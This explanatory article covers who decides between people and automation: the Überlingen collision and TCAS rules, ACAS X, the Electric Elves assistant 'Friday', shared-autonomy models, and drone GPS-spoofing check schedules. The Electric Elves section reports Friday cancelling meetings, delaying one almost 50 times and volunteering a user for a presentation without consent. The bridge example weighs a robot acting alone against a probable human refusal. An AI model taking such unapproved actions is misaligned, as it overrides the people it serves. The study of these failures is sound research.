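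The rules for controllers also had a gap. Once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. But the rule against interfering applied only after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. The Boeing's report came 23 seconds after its advisory, and the controller did not hear it. He was still giving orders, unaware that he was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft.

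### One controller and two workstations

According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their TCAS advisory. The BFU also names three systemic causes, one being the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules and the other two concerning staffing in Zurich.

Two controllers were on the night shift, but at about 21:15 one released the other to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Neither knew then that the Airbus was coming. The remaining controller had to plan traffic, separate aircraft and guide the Airbus, rolling his chair between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales.

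Technicians were also reorganising the sectors that night, which affected several safeguards:

- **Visual conflict alert.** It was unavailable because the radar system was in a fallback mode, and the controller didn't know this. It would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.
- **Telephones.** The main system was switched off and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen, which took his attention away from the other aircraft.
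- **Help from neighbours.** A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert at 21:33:24. Staff there tried 11 times to phone Zurich but could not get through.
- **Help in the room.** A system manager and a technical expert were present, but the controller had not been told what they were there to do.

The main telephone system was technically working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller. He did not answer the three calls that then came through from Karlsruhe. The audible conflict alert also worked, but nobody in the room noticed it.

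The investigators thought that one controller could have handled three aircraft safely and that the radar was good enough even in fallback mode. But too many safeguards were missing at once, and nobody had assessed the combined risk. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

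### Changing who must obey and who is told

In October 2002, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Katz and colleagues report that pilot procedures now give advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Once controllers learn that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving it separation instructions.

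This settles who has authority, but controllers still have to find out that an advisory exists, so the investigators also recommended sending advisories to them automatically. At Überlingen, this might have helped only a little. The Zurich radar picture updated at about 21:35:00, so at best the controller would have had three seconds to read the advisories before repeating his order. A displayed advisory also doesn't show whether the crew is following it. The controller would have had to compare the "climb" advisory with radar data that showed the Tupolev descending.

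Another approach is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus introduced this on the A380 in 2009, and pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. Automatic execution removes the delay before a pilot responds and makes following the advisory the default. It might not have saved the Tupolev, because the crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to begin descending at almost the moment the advisory came.

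### How ACAS X allows for uncertain pilots

TCAS assumes a fixed response time and projects flight paths in straight lines. Katz and colleagues consider this a factor in the Überlingen collision, because the logic can fail when people behave very differently than assumed. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), uses probabilities instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

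ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each step depends on the current situation, the chosen action and chance. For vertical advisories, the model has four parts:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation
- **Actions:** the possible advisories, including none
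- **Transitions:** the probability of each next state, given random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and a random delay before the pilot responds
- **Costs:** a large cost for a collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory

A computer works out the costs in advance, starting at the moment of a possible collision and moving backwards in time:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + the sum, over all possible next states, of (probability of that state × lowest cost available from it)

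The pilot's delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each time step. If that chance were 20% a second, the average delay would be five seconds, which is what TCAS assumes. But 33% of pilots would still not have responded after five seconds, and 11% would not have after ten. An advisory has to be worth issuing even when these slow responses are taken into account.

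Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. If an advisory would cut the risk of collision from 1% to 0.1%, the expected penalty would be 100 points without it and 20 with it, so ACAS X would issue it. If an advisory would cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.005%, the expected penalty would be 5 points without it and 10.5 with it, so ACAS X would not issue it. In real encounters, the system can also wait, which can be better when two aircraft are almost level and it is not yet clear which will pass above the other.

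The aircraft stores the results in a table. Sensors can't measure the exact state, so ACAS X averages the stored costs over the likely states and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost. It repeats this as the encounter develops.

A pilot following a contrary order poses a different problem from a slow one, though. ACAS X would account for the Tupolev's descent because its state includes the other aircraft's vertical speed. But it uses the same coordination messages as TCAS and heavily penalizes any advisory that conflicts with one. If the Tupolev's unit had sent the Boeing's unit a message not to climb, the Boeing's unit would have had little room to reverse its advisory until that message changed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists pilot delay, sensor noise and the need to limit alerts among the reasons some collision risk remains.

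### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The tower controller had approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, which made the crew responsible for seeing and avoiding the jet. Unlike at Überlingen, no automatic system gave a conflicting order. The jet's TCAS worked as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, but it does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at roughly 300 feet.

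The transfer of control gave the task to people who had to judge another aircraft's path by eye at night, which Überlingen had already shown to be hard. The Tupolev's captain-in-training apparently saw the Boeing 56 seconds before the collision, when it looked about as wide as a 1.5-millimetre object one metre away. Eight seconds before the collision, it looked only about 10 millimetres wide on the same scale. The BFU investigators concluded that neither crew could have judged the danger by sight in time to avoid the collision.

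The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed its investigation in early 2026. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The NTSB's probable cause statement, as quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable* adds that the route had no procedures to reduce the danger and that several organisations had failed to address known risks.

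Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to introduce ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters. It would give helicopter crews advisories too, but whether it could prevent a similar collision would depend partly on how close to the ground those advisories stayed active.

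## An office assistant that must decide when to ask

ACAS X allows for pilots who respond late, but it can't postpone the encounter. If an office assistant asks its user about a meeting and gets no answer, it can keep waiting, decide by itself or move the meeting to gain time. Research on adjustable autonomy studies agents that make such choices, passing decisions to people and taking them back as the situation changes.

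*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a mathematical approach to deciding when an assistant should ask its user, which the researchers developed after an earlier approach failed in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations, ordered lunch and posted the user's location on a web page. It contacted users through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm VII handheld computers.

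Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday but might not see the question, and the other attendees would wait in the meeting room until somebody decided. CODA moves tasks when an index such as workload passes a threshold, whereas Friday had to weigh the downsides of each decision separately.

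### Four mistakes

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It learned two decision trees from these examples, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask.

Once this version had asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues were sitting in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision. This worked better, but when Friday began running around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

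- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when Pynadath didn't answer in time.
- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit kept a decision from staying forever with a user who was away, but it also made Friday take the decision back after five minutes whether or not it was able to make a good one. The 50 delays, by contrast, happened because Friday did not account for how the whole series would burden the other attendees, although each delay followed a rule that it had learned correctly.

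### Writing down who decides and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A gives it to the agent. A number in brackets is the maximum time that party has to decide. D changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by moving a deadline.

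| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once |
| H | The human gets the decision and keeps it |
| H(5)A | The human has five minutes, then the agent decides |
| HDA | The human gets the decision; if no answer comes, the agent postpones the meeting to allow more time, and finally decides by itself |
| ADH | The agent tries to decide; if it can't do so in time, it postpones the meeting and then asks the human |

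The first version of Friday used the strategy H whenever it had learned to ask. Adding a time limit changed this to H(5)A. The longer strategies let an agent consult someone who makes good decisions but is often unavailable, because the agent can take the decision back before the delay does much harm.

Many rules for deciding when to ask don't cover what the agent should do if nobody answers. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard rule under which a model passes a case to an expert if its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999, had the same gap. It could act, do nothing or start a dialogue with a user who was sitting at the computer.

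### What a strategy is worth

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, which is its average result if the same situation occurred many times. They need four inputs: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what waiting costs the team, and the costs and benefits of moving the deadline. For a strategy that asks the human and takes the decision back at time T, the formula is:

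expected utility = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(human) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no reply by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the quality of a party's decision and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until t. The integral adds up the cases where the human replies in time, and the last term covers the case where the agent has to decide.

Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average reply takes ten minutes. At minute t, waiting costs 0.05t points a minute, which adds up to W(t) = 0.025t². The formula then simplifies to 5 + (1 + 0.5T) × e^(−0.1T), with these results:

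| When the agent takes the decision back | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 6.00 |
| After 5 minutes | 7.12 |
| After 8 minutes | 7.25 |
| After 20 minutes | 6.49 |
| After 30 minutes | 5.80 |
| Never | 5.00 |

The best time to stop waiting is 8 minutes, when the expected gain from another minute no longer exceeds the loss from delay. The human has roughly a 10% chance of replying in the next minute, and a reply would raise the value of the decision by 4 points, so the expected gain is about 0.4 points. The loss from each extra minute rises steadily and reaches 0.4 points at minute 8. By then, the human has had a 55% chance of replying.

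In this example, the five-minute limit in Friday's first version would have been almost as good as the best plan. But if the agent's decision were worth only 1 point, the limit would give an expected utility of 4.09, which is worse than waiting forever, while the best plan would be to wait 18 minutes, with an expected utility of 5.83. Scerri and colleagues estimated that the user's decisions were about as good as Friday's for some meetings and ten times better for others, so no fixed limit could have suited both kinds of meeting.

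Taking a decision back after a time limit makes sense only when each further minute of waiting loses more points than the last, or when a reply becomes less likely as time passes. If waiting always lost 0.3 points a minute, another minute would always be worthwhile, and the agent should never take the decision back. If it always lost 0.5 points a minute, the agent should never ask.

Now suppose the agent could postpone the meeting at minute 8, which would reset the penalty for waiting to zero. Giving the human another 8 minutes would be worth 7.25 points, compared with 6 for deciding immediately, so the delay would be worthwhile if its own penalty were less than 1.25 points. But if every delay carried the same penalty, a second and a third would be worthwhile too, and the agent could easily repeat Friday's series of almost 50 delays. To prevent this, the penalty has to rise with each delay.

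No strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 people and agents who could make a decision, and found that in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, handing the decision to whoever would make it best was usually enough. When the harm grew quickly, the best strategy usually gave that party a short time to decide and then took the decision back.

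### Choosing a strategy with a Markov decision process

The formula assumes that circumstances stay the same while the agent waits, but a user might leave the office and become harder to reach. Friday therefore needed a method that could change strategy partway through. Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, the kind of model used in ACAS X, but with rewards as well as costs.

The probabilities in such a model depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters, such as how often Friday has already delayed a meeting. The solution is a *policy*, which gives the best action for every state. An algorithm finds it by working backwards, as for ACAS X, but picks the action with the highest expected value instead of the lowest expected cost.

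The waiting example shows how this works in one-minute steps, each with a 9.5% chance of a reply. At minute 8, taking the decision back is worth 6 points, leaving aside points already lost by waiting. Waiting another minute is worth 0.095 × 10 + 0.905 × 6 − 0.425 = 5.96, so the agent should take the decision back. At minute 7, the agent loses only 0.375 points for the extra minute, so waiting is worth 6.01 and the agent should wait. Working backwards to the start gives a value of 7.20. This is slightly below 7.25 because the agent loses points for a whole minute even if the reply comes partway through it.

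Friday's model had about 2,800 states for each meeting, based on who was in charge of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, how long it was until the meeting and whether the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The model rewarded Friday according to the value of the meeting and of the user's presence. It penalized making colleagues wait, rescheduling and interrupting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. The penalty for a fourth delay was infinite.

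Under one resulting policy, Friday asks the user, waits if there is no answer, and later delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. If another user moves to the meeting room after Friday asks, the policy can specify a different next step.

Users could also impose rules that took priority over expected utility. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them whenever they were in their office at meeting time, because they knew they would answer. These rules let users keep authority over particular decisions without supplying probabilities. Ten rules combined from all the users ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states, but no individual user was able or willing to write ten.

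### Seven months of use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistant usually made at least half of the delays by itself. The assistants also ran auctions to choose presenters for seven research meetings. They picked the presenter for five, and a person picked for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

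After the new model replaced the decision trees, Friday never repeated any of the four mistakes. Its remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about delayed meetings because the assistants informed everyone.

The calculated utilities help explain the improvement. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once had a utility of 14.8, asking and then taking the decision back had 41.9, and asking and waiting forever had −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking was worth no more than deciding at once, because a reply was unlikely to come in time. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday's behaviour matched these predictions almost exactly, but only when they left out the delays Friday often made before asking. That omission is considerable because each delay affected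 everyone at the meeting.

The model also showed that a simpler method would do for the auctions. They were all much alike, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human and then decided. In three recorded auctions, the simple version would have closed the bidding within hours of the original.

USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* reported that the researchers were testing the system on themselves, which weakens the evidence from use. They understood how Friday worked and had a reason to tolerate it. They also didn't compare users of the new model with users of a simpler one over the same period, so the absence of catastrophic mistakes is stronger evidence against the decision trees than for this particular replacement.

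*Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later review of what had gone wrong, reports that the researchers had not anticipated problems with adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms. They had set out to study how software agents coordinate as a team. Users felt they had less privacy because their location was on a web page, and some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

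### When one party proposes and the other responds

In Electric Elves, a reply from the user settles the decision. In other settings, one party may propose an action and the other may accept it, reject it or not be paying attention. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) outlines a way to include such exchanges in a plan. It draws on Pilot Authorization and Control of Tasks, an approach to dividing work between pilots and automation.

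The paper's example is a robot that reaches a snow-covered bridge. A human has to steer it across by remote control, even if another choice is more efficient according to the robot's model. If the human's attention is fading, the robot could delay, ask for confirmation or continue alone. The plan takes into account how each choice would affect the crossing and the human's later attention and authority. This short paper leaves its proofs and experiments to a longer version.

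In October, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, set out a detailed model of this kind. Its state has three parts:

- the state of the task, such as the robot's position
- the autonomy level, which specifies how the parties divide control and authority
- the human's level of attention

Each step involves a *joint action*, which pairs one action by the robot with one by the human. The robot can execute an action, advise it, request authorisation for it or do nothing. The human can execute an action by remote control, consider authorising a proposal, request advice or do nothing. A function then maps the joint action, the autonomy level and the attention level to a kind of interaction.

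| Interaction | Robot's part | Human's part | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Does nothing | Executes | The human carries out the action |
| Full autonomy | Executes | Does nothing | The robot carries out the action |
| Advice | Advises | Considers the proposal | The human carries out the proposal or chooses something else |
| Authorisation | Requests authorisation | Considers the proposal | The robot carries out the proposal if the human accepts it; otherwise the human takes over |
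| Recovery | Makes a proposal | Is not attentive enough to respond | A fallback procedure takes over |

The same proposal can therefore lead to different actions. If the robot suggests crossing a bridge, an attentive human considers it, but an inattentive one may ignore it and trigger the recovery procedure. The function can also rule out a joint action, for example if the robot has no authority to act alone.

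Shekhar and colleagues call this meaning of a joint action its semantics. They separate it from the physical results so that a designer can change the rules for how people respond to advice without rewriting those for how the robot moves.

### A disagreement about three bridges

The October paper illustrates the model with a human and a robot choosing between three bridges. Each bridge brings an immediate reward or penalty, followed by a possible later reward. The human gives later rewards a weight of 0.2, and the robot gives them a weight of 0.99. The table applies the paper's formula, immediate reward + weight × probability × later reward, to all three bridges.

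| Bridge | Immediate reward (human / robot) | Later reward | Value to the human | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 / 15 | 10, with 80% probability | 16.6 | 22.9 |
| 2 | −15 / −40 | 150, with 99% probability | 14.7 | 107.0 |
| 3 | −15 / 20 | 112, with 90% probability | 5.2 | 119.8 |

Left alone, the human would take bridge 1 and the robot would take bridge 3. Bridge 2 has the largest later reward, and the human can cross it at a lower cost than the robot. If the robot advises bridge 2 and the human accepts, the result is −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132 points. If the human rejects the advice, they take bridge 1, for 16.6 points. With p as the probability that the human accepts:

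value of advising = p × 132 + (1 − p) × 16.6

If the human is attentive and accepts advice with 95% probability, advising is worth about 126 points, compared with 120 for the robot crossing bridge 3 alone. The human and robot would then most likely settle on a bridge that neither would have chosen separately. If the human is inattentive and accepts with 20% probability, advising is worth only about 40 points. Advising and crossing alone are worth the same when the probability of acceptance is about 90%.

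This comparison mixes two standards, because it values an accepted proposal with the robot's long-term weight and a rejected one with the human's short-term weight. Using the robot's weight for both would lower the threshold only slightly, to about 0.89. A bigger problem is that the human has no clear reason to accept, since bridge 2 is worth slightly less than bridge 1 by their own standard. They would prefer bridge 2 if their weight on the future rose from 0.2 to just over 0.21, so a little more attention could change their mind. The 95% is still an assumption.

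Below the threshold, the calculation favours acting without the human because the human would probably refuse. If that refusal is supposed to be binding, the designer has to use the autonomy level to prohibit the robot from acting alone. Friday's users did something similar when they required it to ask.

### What the October paper proved and tested

Shekhar and colleagues proved two properties of their model. The interactions divide all valid combinations of joint action and context into separate groups, so a designer can specify each kind of response once and reuse it. The whole model is also still an ordinary Markov decision process, so existing algorithms can solve it. Both properties follow quite directly from the definitions and don't show that the model can represent anything new. The researchers acknowledge that a well-organised conventional model could produce the same behaviour.

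The simulation used an 8-by-9 grid with three bridges, each leading to a corridor that the robot could not leave. The researchers examined advice at four positions and five levels of attention. At the start, the simulated human accepted the advice only 50% to 56% of the time, but giving it was still better than staying silent. Above bridge 1, acceptance rose from 56% at the lowest attention to about 92% at the two highest levels.

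The best advice could also depend on the human's attention. Above bridge 2, the robot's best suggestion was to move left at the three lower attention levels and to cross the bridge at the two higher ones. In the model, a more attentive human is more likely both to accept the suggestion to cross and to complete the crossing.

No people took part. The simulated human looked one step ahead, estimated the value of each action and chose actions with higher estimates more often. The results therefore apply to this model of a human, and real people may respond to advice differently. The researchers have not measured whether their method saves designers work.

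### Where the numbers come from

For Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstation, an hour on a Palm handheld and two days when asked whether to give a presentation. They assumed a user's answer was always correct. They also chose the weights for rescheduling, waiting and the value of a meeting, then varied them to see how the policy changed. The policy changed little near the chosen values, but elsewhere small changes in the weights could alter it sharply.

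In one of these tests, Friday asked its user more often as the penalty for rescheduling rose but then, surprisingly, less often as it rose further. Friday needed the user most at intermediate penalties, because it could simply move the meeting when the penalty was low and be confident that moving it was wrong when the penalty was very high.

In the waiting example, suppose the agent expects the user to reply in 10 minutes on average, so it plans to wait 8 minutes before taking the decision back. If the user takes an hour on average, this plan is worth 5.03 points, about one point less than deciding at once. Waiting forever would be worth −170 points. Taking the decision back therefore protects the team from most of the harm of a wrong estimate, provided the agent's own decision is acceptable.

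The agent can also misjudge how long to wait if it assumes that replies arrive at a constant rate. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at their desk, where replies take five minutes on average, or away from it, where they take an hour. The overall rate starts close to 0.1 a minute, as in the original example. But after 8 minutes of silence, the probability that the user is at the desk has fallen from 50% to 19%. The agent should take the decision back after a little over 5 minutes instead of 8. Friday could avoid some of this error by tracking where its user was.

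For the bridges, the uncertain number is the probability that the human accepts the robot's advice. If the robot expects 95% but the human accepts only 80% of the time, advising is worth about 109 points, 11 fewer than crossing bridge 3 alone. If the robot makes the opposite mistake, it gives no advice and loses about 6 points. The October model also assumes that the robot knows how attentive the human is. That estimate would be wrong if the human were looking at the screen but thinking about something else.

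Even accurate numbers can become outdated once people start using the system. The users who arrived early for meetings changed the behaviour that Friday was trying to predict. Neither model represents a human who deliberately exploits the agent's policy. Doing so would require modelling the interaction as a game against an adversary.

Reply times also depend on how many other questions the person has to answer. Scerri and colleagues planned each decision in isolation, but noted that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for several AI agents that put questions to the same person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask for it or continue with other parts of its task. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

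An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because the person can reply while it continues. Which question the person should answer next depends on all the waiting questions, so ranking each task separately doesn't always give the best order. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, their method's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. However, the method received the correct probabilities in advance, and the person's answers were always right.

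Current AI agents face the same decisions with a much wider range of tools. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies to determine when such agents act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The models would also have to cover uncertain results from tools, the agent's permissions and whether an action can be undone. An assistant can't take back a sent email as easily as Friday could move a meeting. But an agent that asked about everything would burden people with requests they may lack the time or knowledge to judge.

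Developers can't reliably get the missing numbers by asking a language model when it would consult its user. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios, with three computer science students providing the human judgements. Every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. A developer who relied on the model's judgements would therefore expect more questions than the user would receive.

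## Computing when a drone operator should check the aircraft's position

A drone with a falsified satellite position can't signal that it needs help, because its instruments show it on course. Someone therefore has to decide in advance when a person should check its position. An office assistant, by contrast, can ask for help when it reaches a decision that its user would make better.

In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends fake satellite signals so that a drone miscalculates its position and drifts off its route. The operator's map shows the false position, but the drone's camera still shows the ground below it, so the operator can detect the attack by comparing the two. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) computes when the operator should make this comparison and which route would make it easiest.

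### A game with delayed moves

The model is a stochastic game, in which players choose moves and chance decides some of the outcomes. One player is the drone together with the software that advises its operator, and the other is the attacker. The drone moves across a grid one square at a time, in any of eight directions. To avoid automatic detection, the attacker can divert each move only slightly. If the drone heads north, it may go north, north-east or north-west. After three moves north it could be in any of seven squares, and after four in any of nine, while the map shows it in the middle one.

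Standard software for solving such games assumes that both players can see everything. It might recommend a check whenever the attacker has pushed the drone east, which is useless advice because the drone has no way to detect the push. Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, solved this problem by changing the order of play:

1. The drone makes all its moves up to the next check, and the model stores them.
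2. The attacker then goes through the stored moves and diverts any of them, which determines the drone's true position.
3. The operator compares the map with the camera view. The probability of a correct answer depends on both the reported position and the true one.
4. If the check succeeds, the model corrects the reported position and a new round starts from there. If it fails, the model discards the attacker's moves, and the drone flies on or the operator tries again.

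In the reordered game, the attacker moves after the drone, so the drone's plan can't depend on the attacker's moves. Elfar, Wang and Pajic proved that this game gives the same probabilities as the original whenever the drone's position becomes known. But the attacker effectively sees the whole plan before responding, so the resulting plans are cautious, and some missions may have no acceptable plan.

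### From the game to a schedule

For each possible number of moves before the next check, the solver looks for the route with the best guaranteed result:

guaranteed chance = highest value over all routes of (lowest value over all attacks of the probability that the drone avoids hazards, reaches a checkpoint and gets a correct check)

Suppose the operator's chance of a correct check is between 60% and 95% on one route, depending on the attack, and between 80% and 85% on another. The solver would choose the second route, because it guarantees at least 80%.

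The planner then joins these stretches into a complete mission and limits the total number of checks to cap the operator's workload. Within that limit, the schedule maximises the chance that each check is correct.

In the main case study, on a 10-by-10 grid, checks became less reliable the longer the drone flew without one. Waiting six moves before the first check was a good compromise because it added less distance to the route than checking slightly earlier or later. The drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. On the smaller map in the companion paper, it needed at least three, and its chance of arriving was then between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on the attacker.

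The cap applies to each drone separately. An operator who supervised six drones for 18 minutes, with five checks per drone, would make 30 checks, or one every 36 seconds on average. The model does not prevent several checks from falling due at once.

Building the model used to compute the schedule took about 3 seconds for a three-move stretch but 92 minutes for an eight-move one. The longer wait is acceptable before take-off, but not if the operator changes the route during the flight.

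### How accurately people check

Elfar and colleagues tested whether people could do the task by having 36 participants supervise simulated drones in two missions, one with a low workload and one with a high one. The participants made 641 checks while also steering drones around hazards and counting road intersections in the camera view. They compared the map and the camera view in three main ways.

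| What participants compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Participants controlled three drones in one mission and six in the other, to vary their workload. Hazards did over three times as much damage to the drones in the six-drone mission, but participants detected attacks about equally well in both. This gives some support for leaving workload and operator skill out of the accuracy model. Each mission lasted only 18 minutes, though, and participants with more video game experience did better.

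Participants correctly identified 78% of real attacks and 84% of false alarms. About half of the warnings they received were real, probably a far higher share than an operator checking on a routine schedule would see. If only one check in 100 took place during an attack, these rates would produce about 16 false reports of spoofing and 0.8 correct ones per 100 checks, so about 95% of the reports would be wrong. The operator might soon stop taking the checks seriously.

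The schedule uses probabilities derived from a separate survey rather than using these measured rates directly. In the survey, people rated how similar 100 pairs of locations looked on a five-point scale. A machine-learning model predicted these ratings from features such as roads and buildings, and the researchers treated its predictions as probabilities. If two different places had a predicted similarity of 0.3, for example, the operator's chance of telling them apart would be 0.7. This is a plausible way to rank locations, but similarity ratings don't measure how often operators succeed. Errors in the probabilities would also accumulate over several checks. A mission that needed five correct checks in a row would succeed 59% of the time if each check had a 90% chance of being correct, but only 33% of the time if each had an 80% chance.

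Two other assumptions favour the schedule. The model treats each repeated check as independent of the last one, although an operator who can't tell two similar suburbs apart will probably fail again a moment later. The model also corrects the drone's position after every successful check, but the participants only judged whether the two positions matched. An operator who notices a mismatch still has to find out where the drone is.

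To evaluate the routes, the researchers showed people an image of the target and two images of places where an attacked drone might end up, one from the shortest route and one from the safest. One group found the places from the safest route easier to tell apart from the target, as intended. The other group showed no clear difference, and its members said they had too little time to inspect both images. None of these participants flew a mission with the computed schedule, so the study doesn't show that the schedule would catch more attacks than checking at regular intervals.

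### What followed

That comparison still appears to be missing. Duke University's project page lists four papers, none later than 2019. One of them, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two dominant patterns in how operators checked, but found no significant difference in how often operators using each pattern were right. Elfar's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling and Design of Assured and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), includes the drone schedules and also uses stochastic games to route droplets on biochips.

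*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes a drone mission that models the operator in more detail. The quality of the operator's images depends on proficiency, workload and fatigue, and if an image is bad, the drone has to loiter while the operator tries again. However, workload in that model is randomly high or low, so the model can't show how asking for more checks would make the operator busier.

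The mathematics of games has also moved on to the question of who should fly. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the human and the machine as players with the same goal. While the machine is in control, a human who acts without its agreement should try to take over only if:

expected saving from human control ≥ cost of taking over / p

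If taking over carries a 2-point penalty, the saving has to be at least 2.5 points when p is 0.8 and at least 10 points when p is 0.2. In a simulation of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) holding its altitude, this approach led to a lower penalty than leaving either party permanently in control.

This paper defines p as the probability that the human uses the right to override, but the companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds. An inattentive operator and a slow interface could produce the same p but would need different remedies. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated p on real operators.

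### Learning a model of the human

A method from November 2025 replaces such single probabilities with a model of how a person responds as events unfold. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use it to check whether a given level of automation can meet its goals. HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers control physical equipment together. Their example is a driver following another car on a single-lane road:

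1. A simulation of human thinking called ACT-R plays the driver. It reads the time gap to the car ahead and chooses an acceleration.
2. A learning algorithm presents the simulation with different sequences of gaps and records its responses. From these it builds a much simpler model, which had 13 states and 52 transitions in this case.
3. A solver called UPPAAL treats the driver, the other car and sensor errors as opponents in a game. It searches for a strategy that achieves the automation's goals whatever these opponents do. This automatic construction of a strategy is called synthesis.
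4. If there is no such strategy, the designers refine the driver model or allow the automation to do more.

A level of automation is a set of permitted actions. If the automation may only warn the driver, and the model includes a driver who keeps accelerating after a warning, the solver would find no safe strategy. The designers might then allow the automation to brake. The version that Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested could leave the driver alone, prompt the driver to look at the gap again, or brake, and UPPAAL found a strategy for it.

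This strategy guarantees that the following car never reaches the position of the car ahead before arriving at its destination. The guarantee covers every sequence of events in the model, which test drives could not do. It doesn't include arrival, since a car that stopped forever would also satisfy the condition.

The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the learned 13-state model. That model simplifies ACT-R, which is itself a simplification of human thinking. The algorithm compared the learned model with ACT-R using random tests, which can miss rare responses. Unlike a real driver, the learned model always reacts the same way to the same sequence of gaps.

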